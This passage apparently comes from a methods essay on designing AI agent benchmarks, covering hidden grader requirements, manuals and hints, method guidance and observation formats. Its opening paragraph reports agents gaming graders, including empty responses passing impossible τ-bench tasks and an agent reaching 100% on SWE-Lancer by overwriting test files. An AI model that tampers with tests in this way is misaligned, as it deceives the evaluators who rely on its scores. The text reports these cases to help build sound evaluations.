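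The other worry is that an agent that knows the criteria may do the minimum to satisfy them, and graders often check too little. METR (2026) paid maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review patches that had passed the tests, and found that they would not merge many of them. But keeping the criteria secret is weak protection, because an agent can exploit a grader without knowing them. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because those tasks were deliberately impossible and the grader only checked that nothing had changed. On SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files.

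Disclosing the criterion and protecting the test data works better. A benchmark can tell the agent that it must skip books with several matches without revealing which books the tests will use. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published scientific results, keeps the final test data away from the agent and has a separate agent calculate the score with standard code. Another agent inspects each run for attempts to game the evaluation.

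An evaluator may still want to test whether an agent anticipates unstated needs, as a good colleague would. That is legitimate, provided the agent has some way to discover them. When OpenAI's investigators reviewed SWE-bench Pro, they looked at the surrounding code to separate ambiguity that an agent could resolve by studying a project's conventions from requirements it could not have known. Similarly, a notice beside the panel reading "Log all switching" would give the agent a way to learn that it should use the logbook.

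### Finding hidden requirements before release

1. List everything the grader checks, including names, formats, file locations and time limits. Beside each item, write down the sentence in the agent's materials that states it or the evidence from which the agent could infer it.

2. For each item with nothing beside it, try to construct a correct solution that would fail. If one exists, state the requirement, loosen the check or delete it.

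3. Give the task to several capable people who have seen neither the grader nor the reference solution, with the same materials and tools as the agent. Ask them to record every point at which they had to guess.

4. Run several different agents and read the failures. Zhu and colleagues treat consistent failure on easy tasks as a sign that the tasks may be impossible. Another warning sign is several agents failing the same check with solutions that look correct. Models can do much of this reading. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks, then had investigator agents run the tests and inspect the code, while five engineers reviewed each task separately. The engineers formed a judgement before they saw the automated analysis. They reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so an evaluator who copies this method should also check a random sample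 of the rest.

5. If a hidden requirement turns up after release, correct it, rerun the affected agents and give the benchmark a new version number, so that nobody compares old scores with new ones.

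## Supplying or withholding manuals and hints

An agent that knows what counts as success still has to find out how the environment works. With a manual, it can read much of what it would otherwise have to discover by exploring, such as what RST does on the panel. Exploring an environment and applying written rules are different abilities, and a model may be much better at one than the other.

Researchers once had to show that a program could use a manual at all. Around 2011, Branavan and colleagues built a program that played the strategy game Civilization II, and found that it won more often when it could use the text of the game's manual. Any current language model can read a manual, so researchers now ask how much it helps. The measured effect ranges from almost nothing to nearly the whole score, depending on the experiment.

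### Hint booklets in TextQuests

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) tested how hints affect an agent's performance in 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. Each game could take a human player more than 30 hours. The agent types one command per step for up to 500 steps, sees the full record of its run, and can go back to any earlier point. Its score for a game is the largest share of checkpoints it reached, and the benchmark score is the average across all 25 games.

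Infocom shipped many of the games with printed extras called feelies. Phan and colleagues give every agent the text of the feelies because some games cannot be solved without it. They vary only whether agents receive the InvisiClues, official hint booklets that Infocom sold separately.

One puzzle in *Zork I* involves a control panel at a dam. The first hint is that you can turn a bolt, the second is that you need the wrench, and the third is that you must activate the panel first. Another entry explains where to find the buttons that activate it. Human players uncovered such hints one at a time, usually when they were stuck. The agent has the whole hint booklet in its prompt from the first step, which is more help than most players would have taken.

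| Model | Progress without clues | Progress with clues | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 57.2% | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 26.2 |

The models rank differently with and without the clues. Claude Sonnet 4 is 1.5 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro without them and 3.4 points behind with them. Phan and colleagues ran each model only once per condition, so that swap could be chance. The swap between the two small models is less likely to be. Grok 3 mini leads GPT-5 mini by 6.5 points without clues and trails it by 9.9 with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini score almost the same without clues but are 28 points apart with them. Someone choosing a model for a job with good documentation would learn little from the scores without clues.

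The gain depends on both the value of the hints and the model's ability to use them. To benefit, a model has to find the right entry in a long text, connect it to its current situation and carry out the advice. Grok 3 mini may have gained little because it was bad at one or more of these.

None of the 22 models that Phan and colleagues tested finished a game without clues, so a score based on the number of games finished would have been zero for every model in that condition. With clues, ten models finished at least one game, and GPT-5 finished five.

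GPT-5 still did not finish 20 games with the hints in its prompt. The step limit explains little of this, because extending the runs to 800 steps raised its progress only from 70.0% to 74.7%. The run records show mistakes that a hint booklet does not help with. Models misremembered where they had dropped things, and in *Wishbringer* most of them struggled to get back down a cliff they had climbed, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own record.

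These scores are from 2025 models, and newer ones may get much further. The Center for AI Safety, which developed TextQuests, has since included text adventures in a public dashboard that averages several tests. Its announcement of the dashboard, in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, does not mention whether the agents have the clue booklets. Judging by the 2025 scores, having the booklets could easily add 30 points.

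### What the agent could find out for itself

A manual helps most when the agent has no other good way to get the same information. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh et al., 2026) shows this in three environments by removing documentation from tools, the functions an agent can call to do something outside itself.

The first uses simple functions, such as one that fetches the weather. Hallinan and colleagues gave the functions meaningless names and removed some or all of the documentation. In one version they kept the descriptions but removed the list of inputs each function needs. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored zero because they kept calling the functions with no inputs. With complete documentation, the success rate was 95%. Someone who saw only the zero score might have concluded that these models could not use tools.

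Hallinan and colleagues recovered the missing information by adding a step in which a second model reads the record of an attempt, including any error messages, and rewrites the documentation for the next attempt. The success rate reached 86% after fewer than three rounds on average.

In the second environment, chess, the agent chooses on each turn which of several chess programs will move for it. In one version the programs differ only in strength and look identical from the outside. GPT-5 picked the strongest program every time with documentation and 25% of the time without it. Learning from experience raised this only to 29%, probably because a single move reveals little about the program that chose it. Picking a weaker program is not always a mistake, since it may be good enough to beat a weak opponent, but GPT-5's chess rating also fell from 2341 with documentation to 1572 without it.

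In the third environment, the agent answers obscure questions using search tools that each cover a different kind of document. When GPT-5 also had a tool that searched everything, complete documentation raised its accuracy only from 21.8% to 27.8%, so most of its failures had causes other than incomplete documentation.

The function experiment probably exaggerates how badly agents cope with poor documentation in practice. Hallinan and colleagues had to hide the function names to be sure that the agent had something to discover, but most real tools have names that suggest what they do. A function called `get_weather`, for example, is nearly self-explanatory even without a description.

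*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 104 questions about data spread over several databases. Normally the agent receives a description of each database and its tables, plus some hints about problems in the data. Removing all of this lowered accuracy by only 2 to 5 points, but the agents made 3 to 9 more tool calls per attempt because they looked up the tables themselves.

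In *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026), an agent receives recordings from a simulated physical system, such as a bouncing ball, and must identify which property, if any, changed partway through. The property might be gravity, or how much speed the ball keeps when it bounces. The agent cannot run new experiments, so it cannot be certain what an unexplained column of numbers measures. Bendinelli and colleagues found that a description of the system helped substantially, but the description also explains the possible answers, so part of the benefit may come from understanding the question.

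The panel is more like the databases. An agent can discover most of the manual's rules by tripping breakers, so the manual mainly saves actions. If the simulated panel burned out after the first wrong switch, the manual would be nearly essential.

### When extra information misleads

Supplying all the available information does not always help an agent. Ma and colleagues also removed the hints while keeping the database descriptions, and accuracy rose slightly for two of their three agents.

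| Agent | Descriptions and hints | Descriptions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 50% | 43% |

The increases of 1 and 2 points are too small to show that hints do harm overall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 4 points without them. But the hints had large effects on individual questions, some positive and some negative.

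Ma and colleagues deliberately damaged the data to imitate the messy data in real companies, and the hints describe the damage. One hint, for example, is that `book_id` in one database and `purchase_id` in another refer to the same books in different formats. Ma and colleagues call these descriptions hints, but the descriptions cover a whole dataset, as a manual would, and many questions involve only some of the damage.

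On one question about customer records, an agent found the correct answer, then noticed a hint about damaged identifiers. The hint was relevant to other questions about the same data but not to this one. The agent decided its answer must be wrong because it had not repaired the identifiers, and it reported a different answer. Without the hints, the agent answered correctly in two of five trials.

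By contrast, the hints helped on a government spending dataset where the damage varied from row to row. With the hints, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 54 tool calls per attempt as it worked through the rows. Without them, it made 39, never discovered the damage and gave the wrong answer. An average over all the questions hides both effects, so an evaluator who tests a manual should also check which tasks it helped and which it harmed.

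Researchers have also studied this idea with documentation that people really use. Many software projects now contain a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that explains the project to coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several agents on SWE-bench and another benchmark. It found that these files did not significantly improve performance, even though the agents followed the instructions well and tested and explored the code more thoroughly as a result.

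The files may not have helped because an agent can learn much of what they contain by reading the code. Some instructions may also improve things that the benchmark does not grade, such as whether a change follows the project's conventions. The result therefore shows only that the files did not help agents pass these tests, and they may still be useful to the people who maintain the projects.

How an agent receives the file might also matter. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared putting the whole file in the prompt with pointing the agent to pages it could look up. In most of the projects, those pages covered more than the file did, so the comparison varied both content and delivery. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, classes both studies' results as null or conflicting. It also advises teams to measure the effect of these files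 and maintain them as carefully as configuration. That seems sensible, since an out-of-date manual can mislead an agent on every task.

### Discovering the rules by playing

Letting an agent try the same environment repeatedly helps show how well it can work without a manual. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, wrote 20 text games for this purpose. The agent is told the goal and the available actions but not the rules, some of which are deliberately perverse. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The agent plays most games five times and the five hardest ten times, and can use whatever its harness has kept from earlier attempts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, describes DiG-bench, a similar benchmark of 70 games.

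Claude Opus 5.5 did best in the main comparison of models. On the scale Li and colleagues use for all the games, its best attempt at each game averaged 80.1, and all its attempts averaged 61.0. It scored 23 points higher in its later attempts than in its first ones. Experience seems to have caused this improvement, because the older Claude Opus 5 did not improve when Li and colleagues ran it with nothing carried over between attempts.

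An agent can also improve by memorising moves that happened to work. To check for this, Li and colleagues changed the characters, objects or layout between attempts while keeping the rules fixed. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.9 points to 2.2, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Some weaker agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

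Li and colleagues also recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game, and report that top human players reached higher peak scores than the agents, with 84.3 against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. But 84.3 is the average of the best result any student got in each game, while the agent's figure is an average over three trials. The top five students in each game averaged 75.1, below both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the average for all the students must be lower still. Even the top students averaged only 53.5 over all their attempts, against 61.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. The results are better evidence that a few students found strategies the agents usually missed than that people in general are better at discovering rules. The top students varied their approach more from one attempt to the next, which may be how they found those strategies.

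Agents can score low on these games for reasons other than failing to discover the rules. In a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were dangerous for which guests, but it assigned rooms one at a time without planning ahead and had no safe room left for a later guest. A manual would not have prevented this. In a game about making gems, an agent whose harness turned experience into written rules tried one combination of ingredients that failed, then wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. The main experiments never give the agents the rules, so they cannot show how many points the agents lost by not knowing them.

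Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* supplies the rules of a card game and tests whether agents can develop a good strategy through practice. The game, Earthborne Rangers, can take people dozens of playthroughs to master. Epoch AI gives the agent the rulebook, which does not contain a good strategy, along with a card database and the map. It encourages the agent to take notes and asks it to maximise its score in the last fifth of its playthroughs. In results from July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21.

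### Manuals the model already knows

Infocom's games are about 40 years old, and their solutions, including the InvisiClues, have been online for much of that time. A model may well have trained on them. If so, the evaluator has no way to remove what the model learned, even in the condition that leaves the booklet out of the prompt.

What the models of 2025 remembered from training probably did not matter very much. Several gained more than 30 points when they received the booklets, so whatever they remembered was far less useful than having the text. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 122 text adventures with a very short prompt that gave the goal and suggested trying the "help" command when stuck. The best models averaged less than 15% on the games written for people, even though Cui and colleagues thought it likely that the models had seen material about these games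 in training. Part of the reason was a limit of 100 steps, which would have held even a perfect player to 57% of the points. But a model that remembered the solutions well would still have scored much higher than 15%.

This reassurance may not hold for later models. If one makes 80% progress without the clues, it may be better at exploring or better at remembering, and readers cannot tell which from the score. Models can recall such details. GPT-5.2, for example, remembered a parameter from a particular version of Django.

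A model that already knows how a popular project works will gain little from a manual that explains it, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that agents do not benefit from documentation. This could be another reason Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant improvement on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from well-known projects.

The most direct remedy is to build an environment that did not exist when the model was trained, as Li and colleagues did. The environment can be small. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, a 2026 blog post, describes a ten-room dungeon that one person built to test new models. But the protection weakens once somebody publishes the details. A future model could learn from the post that a player must find a crank handle in the second room and carry it to the fourth. Li and colleagues' paper also has an appendix on what players must learn in each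 game. Their software can generate new versions of a game, some with different values in the hidden rules, which helps as long as knowing the general idea is not enough to win.

Altering an existing environment takes less work. Hallinan and colleagues gave the functions new names in each problem, so that an agent could not recognise them or reuse what it had learned from another problem. An evaluator can also reverse familiar rules, as in the game about the stolen lunch, though this puts an agent with sound knowledge of the world at a disadvantage. That may be acceptable in a test of discovery, but such a test poorly predicts how the agent would do in an ordinary office.

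An altered copy can also show how much an agent relied on what it already knew. Suppose the panel is a commercial product with a manual online. The evaluator could build a copy with a different label on RST and a rule that breakers must be closed from smallest to largest, then run the agent on both panels, with and without the matching manual. Suppose that without the manual, the agent succeeds in 70% of trials on the original but only 20% on the copy. It may have known the original, or the copy may be harder. If it succeeds about 85% of the time on both panels when it has the manuals, the copy is probably no harder, and prior knowledge becomes the likelier explanation. The evaluator could then use the 70% to predict how the agent would do on that product, but should not present it as evidence that the agent can work out an unfamiliar panel.

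## Supplying or withholding the method

An agent can learn what RST does from the panel's manual, but it still has to plan the restart. Method guidance removes some of that planning. An evaluator who names a technique and one who lists every step could both truthfully report that they gave the agent the method, but an agent that succeeds with only the technique's name has done far more of the planning itself.

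*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it matters whether an agent is given the method. It has 60 research projects in 11 fields, from mathematics to robotics, each in four versions. B1 gives the agent a full procedure, B2 only the method, and B3 only the goal and the data. B4 is B3 with irrelevant material added. The data, required outputs and grading are the same in all four versions.

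### One research task at four levels

In the example that Zhou and colleagues print, the agent receives snapshots of a pattern that changes over time on a two-dimensional surface. It must build a model that reproduces the changes, predict the pattern at a later time and calculate several physical quantities.

At B1, the prompt states the governing equation, a relative of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which physicists use for irregular patterns such as flame fronts. It also gives the value of every coefficient. It then explains how to solve the equation by treating the pattern as a sum of waves. Apart from the interactions between waves, each wave grows or shrinks at a rate

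L = −α + kₓ² + μk_y² − νkₓ⁴ − 2γkₓ²k_y² − δk_y⁴

where kₓ and k_y describe how tightly the wave repeats in each direction. The squared terms make long waves grow, and the fourth-order terms damp short ones. Another formula covers the interactions. The prompt finishes with a scheme called ETDRK4 for stepping forward in time, written out almost line by line. The agent mainly has to turn all this into working code.

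B2 drops the equation and the formulas. It describes the equation's components in words (weak damping, growth of long waves, fourth-order terms that stabilise the pattern) and recommends wave-based methods that work when some waves change much faster than others. It mentions ETDRK4 as one of several reasonable choices. The coefficients are in a data file under neutral names, so the agent has to work out which belongs to which term.

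At B3, the agent has the data, the goal, a list of required outputs, and a prompt stating that identifying an approach is part of the task. B4 adds descriptions of other families of equations, a catalogue of alternative techniques, chatter about sport and deadlines, and unhelpful notes such as "maybe it is phase-field or Cahn-Hilliard?"

### What the fall in scores means

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, all but one of them three times. The average scores, out of 100, were:

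| Version | What the agent receives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Full procedure | 50.91 |
| B2 | Method only | 29.10 |
| B3 | Goal and data | 26.62 |
| B4 | Goal and data, plus irrelevant material | 26.99 |

The score falls by 24.29 points from B1 to B3. Removing the procedure but keeping the method accounts for 21.82 of those points, or about nine tenths. Removing the method as well lowers the score by only another 2.48 points. The irrelevant material makes no measurable difference on average.

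Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is "method operationalization", the ability to turn a method into a complete research procedure. If they are right, an agent might know that a problem calls for the numerical method ETDRK4 but be unable to get it to work without a recipe.

The example task suggests a different explanation. One of the agent's objectives is to construct a model of the system, and B1 supplies that model. Moving from B1 to B2 therefore removes both the equation and the instructions for solving it. An agent that is excellent at turning methods into procedures could still lose most of its points by getting the equation wrong. Equations of this family are often chaotic, so a small error in the model can make the forecast inaccurate even if the agent solves the equation well.

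This probably affects many of the 60 tasks, because the contributor guidelines require B1 to include the equations as well as the method and steps. B1 must give away much more in fields where finding the equation is the research than in fields where the equation is in standard textbooks.

The number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) that agents used fits either explanation. They averaged 4.35 million per task at B1, 6.91 million at B2 and about 5.4 million at B3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that naming a method can commit agents to a direction while leaving them to reconstruct the details. But an agent reconstructing a missing equation would also use more tokens.

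An oracle condition could separate the two explanations. The evaluator would give the agent the B2 prompt plus the equation, with its coefficients labelled, but no instructions for solving it. If the average returned to about 50, most of the fall would be due to withholding the equation. If it stayed near 29, the bottleneck that Zhou and colleagues propose would be much more convincing. None of the four levels tests this, so the current results show that agents gain a great deal from a full procedure, but not which part of it they needed.

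The small difference between B2 and B3 is also easy to misread. Agents may already choose suitable methods, or they may choose badly but also fail to make the right method work when told which one to use. Choosing may matter more in other kinds of research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) found that agents rarely chose the right next laboratory experiment unaided, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge.

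### How guidance changes a comparison

Two agents that perform equally well when given a procedure may perform very differently without one. In this table, "ultra" and "xhigh" are settings for how much GPT-5.6 Sol reasons, and ultra is the higher of the two.

| Agent | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 72.29 | 45.80 | 40.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) in Codex | 71.78 | 49.57 | 51.60 |
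| GLM-5.3 in Claude Code | 63.05 | 35.45 | 33.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) in Codex | 62.75 | 42.96 | 40.86 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting are half a point apart at B1 and 10.9 points apart at B3. Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 only once, so some of the B3 gap could be luck, but probably not all of it, because the standard deviation between runs at B3 was at most 3.65 points for each of the other 17 combinations. GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh, with three runs each, are also nearly level at B1 but 7.8 points apart at B3.

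The gap can also close. Claude Opus 5 is 9.5 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh when both have the procedure, and level with it when neither does. A laboratory that writes detailed protocols therefore has a reason to choose Claude Opus 5. One that just gives its agents a goal has none, and would pay about four times as much, $2,728 per run of the benchmark against $684. (These are comparisons of complete agents, because the harnesses differ too.)

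### Steps that leave out the hard part

Explicit steps do not always help this much. *SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems about specialised public databases, where the relevant records appear only after a user sets the right filters. Each problem has two wordings with the same answer, one that sets out steps and one that states a goal.

One problem concerns a 2023 article's predictions of which antibody drugs companies would soon submit for approval. The explicit wording contains instructions to find that article and its 2024 successor, list the predicted drugs from the first, look each one up in the second, and keep those that regulators had approved or begun to review. The goal wording contains only the question of which predicted drugs had reached either stage.

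Across 11 systems, the explicit wording raised the average score for individual table entries by 1.90 points, but the goal wording scored 2.24 points higher when only completely correct rows counted. Neither difference is large enough to show that one wording is better overall.

A review of 156 failed runs suggests why the steps helped so little. In nearly two thirds of them, the agent had drifted to the wrong part of the data or applied the wrong criterion, often after reaching the right website. The steps in the antibody problem specify what to look up and in what order, but not how to keep the search within the right bounds. B1 in ASI-Bench supplies the equation, which may be the hardest thing to find. A long procedure can therefore help less than a short one if it omits what the agent cannot work out.

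Some individual systems also changed more than the small average suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second when given explicit steps and fifth when given goals, while GLM-5.1 rose from third to first. With only 50 problems, some of this reordering is probably chance. But without the steps, Qwen3.6-Plus's score fell from 44.25 to 29.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 56.67 to 65.29.

### Procedures for a whole class of problems

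Employers usually write procedures for kinds of work, not for single tasks. Many agents can now use such procedures as skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or templates. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the ones that seem relevant.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without human-written skills. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7. The paper attributes the difference to training data, which cover the procedures of some fields much better than those of others.

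They also recognised that a skill could become a "hidden answer key", so they required every skill to serve a class of problems and rejected any that contained a task's file names, expected outputs or commands copied from the reference solution.

In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) compared the prompts, skills and graders and found three tasks in which the skill states a grading rule or definition that the prompt leaves out. One task asks for the distance between an earthquake and the edge of a tectonic plate. The grader accepts only answers within ten metres of a reference value, which depends on a particular map projection. Only the skill names that projection. The average score was 3.8% without the skill and 71.2% with it.

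When a task doesn't state the method it requires, failure to use that method is easy to mistake for a weakness in the model. Li, Liu and colleagues describe a run in which the agent identified the right earthquake but answered 3,562 km instead of 3,878 km, and they attribute the error to a wrong coordinate for the plate boundary. Zhang and Long measured the distance over the surface of the globe and got 3,553 km. The agent may have measured the real distance almost correctly and failed because it did not use a flat map.

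The three tasks made up 4% of the comparisons in Zhang and Long's data but 17% of the total gain. Without them, the average gain fell from 17.6 points to 15.3. The audit was not exhaustive, so there may be more cases. Skills still clearly help, since 30 of the 83 tasks with enough data improved by a statistically significant amount.

A workplace might not see the same gain. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, call a hand-picked skill an upper bound because a person has already decided which knowledge is relevant. They add a condition in which the agent has to find the right skill in an installed library, but have not yet published results. An evaluator could also give the guidance only to a simulated researcher and see whether the agent asks for it.

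Li, Liu and colleagues also had agents write their own skills, which a fresh session of the same agent could then use. Pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. This is weak evidence that agents cannot turn a method into a procedure, because in 10 of 12 runs that the team examined from two of the harnesses, the agent never opened the skill. The clearest success, on a task about fixing a website, came from a skill that was in effect an answer key, since it named the faulty components and listed every element the grader checked.

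### Wrong and outdated procedures

Thirteen of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills than without. Li, Liu and colleagues read some of the runs and attributed the drops to skills that prescribed needlessly heavy methods, replaced a better approach or led agents to software they could not debug. For example, one exam-scheduling skill sets up an optimisation problem with about 245,000 yes-or-no variables, while the reference solution uses a much lighter search.

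These explanations are plausible, but Zhang and Long found no task with a statistically significant loss. With three trials per condition, they could reliably detect only losses of more than about 24 points. They also used held-out trials to check the combinations of agent and task that had seemed to do worse with skills. The average loss was 6.9 points, so some of the harm is real, but the data cannot show which tasks it affects.

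*Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful guidance by deliberately damaging the guidance given to agents. The tasks included navigating a village, cooking meals, fighting through dungeons and using copies of real websites. The goal was always clear, and every task remained solvable despite the flaws in the guidance. The table shows success rates for two small models.

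| Guidance | GPT-4.1 mini, village | GPT-4o mini, village | GPT-4.1 mini, dungeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 85% | 63% | 70% |
| Contains errors | 72% | 19% | 12% |
| Correct until the environment changed | 65% | 24% | 42% |
| None | 30% | 32% | 16% |

In the village, GPT-4o mini did worse with wrong directions than with none, while GPT-4.1 mini did much better with them. In the dungeon, a wrong recipe for a weapon removed all the benefit of having a guide, and GPT-4.1 mini did slightly worse than with no guide. The effect of an error evidently depends on the model and on what the error is about.

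Leaving out steps can be just as damaging. On a copy of Reddit, GPT-4o succeeded in 87% of tasks when given all the steps, 37% when some were missing and 11% with no guidance. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues removed half the steps, and the agent sometimes did worse than with no guidance.

Warning the agent that its guidance might be wrong had mixed results. In cooking tasks where stored ingredients had disappeared, adding a warning and an example of how to recover raised success from 48% to 60%. When the guidance was perfect, the same addition lowered success from 65% to 58%, because the agent began to treat correct instructions as possibly wrong.

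These models are old and mostly small, so current agents may notice flaws more often. The B4 results in ASI-Bench are mildly encouraging, since misleading suggestions did no harm on average. But those suggestions were tentative notes among obvious clutter, whereas an outdated workplace procedure looks just like a correct one.

### Telling execution from copying

In one of the cooking runs, the guide said to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn was not ripe. The agent then saw corn on sale at the store but refused to buy it, because the guide said that corn came from the farm. With a correct guide, the agent would have appeared competent at cooking.

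The same thing could happen on the panel. Suppose the evaluator supplies this procedure:

> Press RST. Switch off B3, B7 and F2. Switch on M, then F1, F2 and F3, then B1 to B10. Switch on B11, wait ten seconds, and switch on B12.

If the agent acts through named commands, a short script could pass this test by turning each phrase into an action, without looking at the panel. A high score would then show only that the agent can read and copy. If the agent has to use a mouse, a high score would also show that it can find the switches, which may be worth knowing.

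A procedure for the whole class of problems would leave more to do:

> Release any emergency power-off. Switch off every breaker that stayed on. Restore power from the main breaker down, and start large motors one at a time.

Now the agent has to work out which breakers stayed on and which circuits have motors, and notice if a step fails. A score under this procedure measures execution, the ability to adapt a known method to a particular case and carry it out. It still doesn't show whether the agent could have devised the method.

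B1 in ASI-Bench also measures execution, even though it gives agents a lot of information, including the formulas. No script could translate those formulas phrase by phrase into a finished project, and the average agent still lost about half the points. But the score should not count as evidence that an agent can find the equation itself.

An evaluator who is unsure which of the two a test measures can change the starting position and keep the procedure the same. If B9 had stayed on instead of B7, an agent that followed the first procedure word for word would trip M, while one that understood the purpose of the steps would notice B9, switch it off and carry on. The evaluator needs to tell the agent whether it may depart from the procedure. Where staff must follow the written steps or stop, the correct response is to stop and report the problem, and an agent that switched off B9 would fail.

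## Choosing how much of the environment's state to reveal

An agent can notice that B9 stayed on instead of B7 only if its observations show B9. The evaluator decides separately how much of the state to reveal in observations and how much to explain in feedback.

An agent may see the panel perfectly and still not understand why M tripped. If it receives a full explanation of every trip, it may hardly need to look at the panel. Many experiments change what the agent sees and how much is explained to it at the same time, and sometimes the available actions too, which makes their results hard to interpret.

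### Screenshots, parsed text and exact state

*StarBench* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on battles in Honkai: Star Rail, a turn-based game in which the player directs a team of four characters. With direct control, the agent received a screenshot and replied with the coordinates of a click and a key to press. With tool assistance, it named a character, a move and a target, and software found the target and clicked it. Other software read the small text on the screen, such as each character's remaining health, and added it to the prompt. Another condition kept the named moves but left this text out of the prompt.

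The table shows the average share of battles won against five bosses, with eight attempts at each.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Named moves, no added text | 32.5% | 32.5% | 2.5% |
| Named moves and added text | 90% | 75% | 7.5% |

The zeros don't measure strategy, because the agents mostly clicked in the wrong place. The game kept its default target, and the agents went on using the same basic attack. A program that picked named moves at random won 5% of the battles, more than any model won with direct control. These models date from 2024, so the zeros are also a poor guide to how well current agents use a mouse.

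*lmgame-Bench* (2025) supplies more information in response to a similar floor effect. It tests 13 models on six well-known video games, including Tetris and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Without help, 40% of the runs by models that accept images failed to beat random play. The benchmark therefore adds a perception module and a memory module. In the grid-based games, the perception module replaces the picture with a table of facts such as "Box at (2,3)", read from the game's own data. The memory module keeps recent moves and lessons from earlier mistakes. With the modules, 86.7% of runs beat random play.

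That makes it much easier to tell the models apart, but a high score no longer shows that a model can read the screen. (VideoGameBench, another video game benchmark, gives agents only the raw screen.) The perception module also does not always supply the exact game state. In Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney, OpenAI's o3 describes the image in words, so every model's score depends partly on how well o3 reads images.

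### When two obstacles hide each other

Neither experiment fully separates what the agent sees from how it acts. Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCraft*, did this with current models on eight stages of Minecraft, such as making stone tools or finding diamonds. They paused the game while the agent was thinking, then varied the observations and actions independently. The scores for Claude Opus 5.5 are the average percentage of checkpoints it reached:

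| Observation | Mouse and keyboard | Named actions |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 38.4 | 32.6 |
| Text | 38.6 | 81.0 |

Replacing the agent's screenshots with text did not help on its own, and neither did replacing its mouse and keyboard with named actions. Making both changes more than doubled the score, so an evaluator who tested each change separately would have wrongly concluded that neither mattered.

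Part of the explanation is that an agent with only screenshots had to give the target of a named action as pixel coordinates, so it still had to find the target in the image. With text and a mouse, the agent knew its position but still had to steer the camera. The named-action tools also came with a map and a place for notes, so some of the gain may be due to memory. Xie and colleagues ran each stage only once, so the 5.8-point drop in the top row could easily be due to chance, but the jump to 81.0 is much too large for that.

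Using a mouse and keyboard, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 when it had both screenshots and a short text readout of its position, health and inventory, against about 38 with either alone. The other three systems did best with text alone, but Claude's result shows that exact text cannot always replace a picture, which may contain useful details that the text omits.

### Accessibility trees in computer-use tests

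Evaluators of agents that use ordinary software face the same choice. Many programs and websites provide an accessibility tree, which describes the elements on the screen in text for tools such as screen readers. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without this tree on 2,910 web tasks, such as picking a date or filtering a table, that take a person a median of two steps.

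| Model | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 50.5% |

GPT-5 mini ranks second with the tree and last without it. The first column would badly mislead someone choosing a model for a system that offers only screenshots. But the gap reflects differences in acting as well as reading, because agents with the tree could act on an element by giving its identifier, while the others had to click on coordinates.

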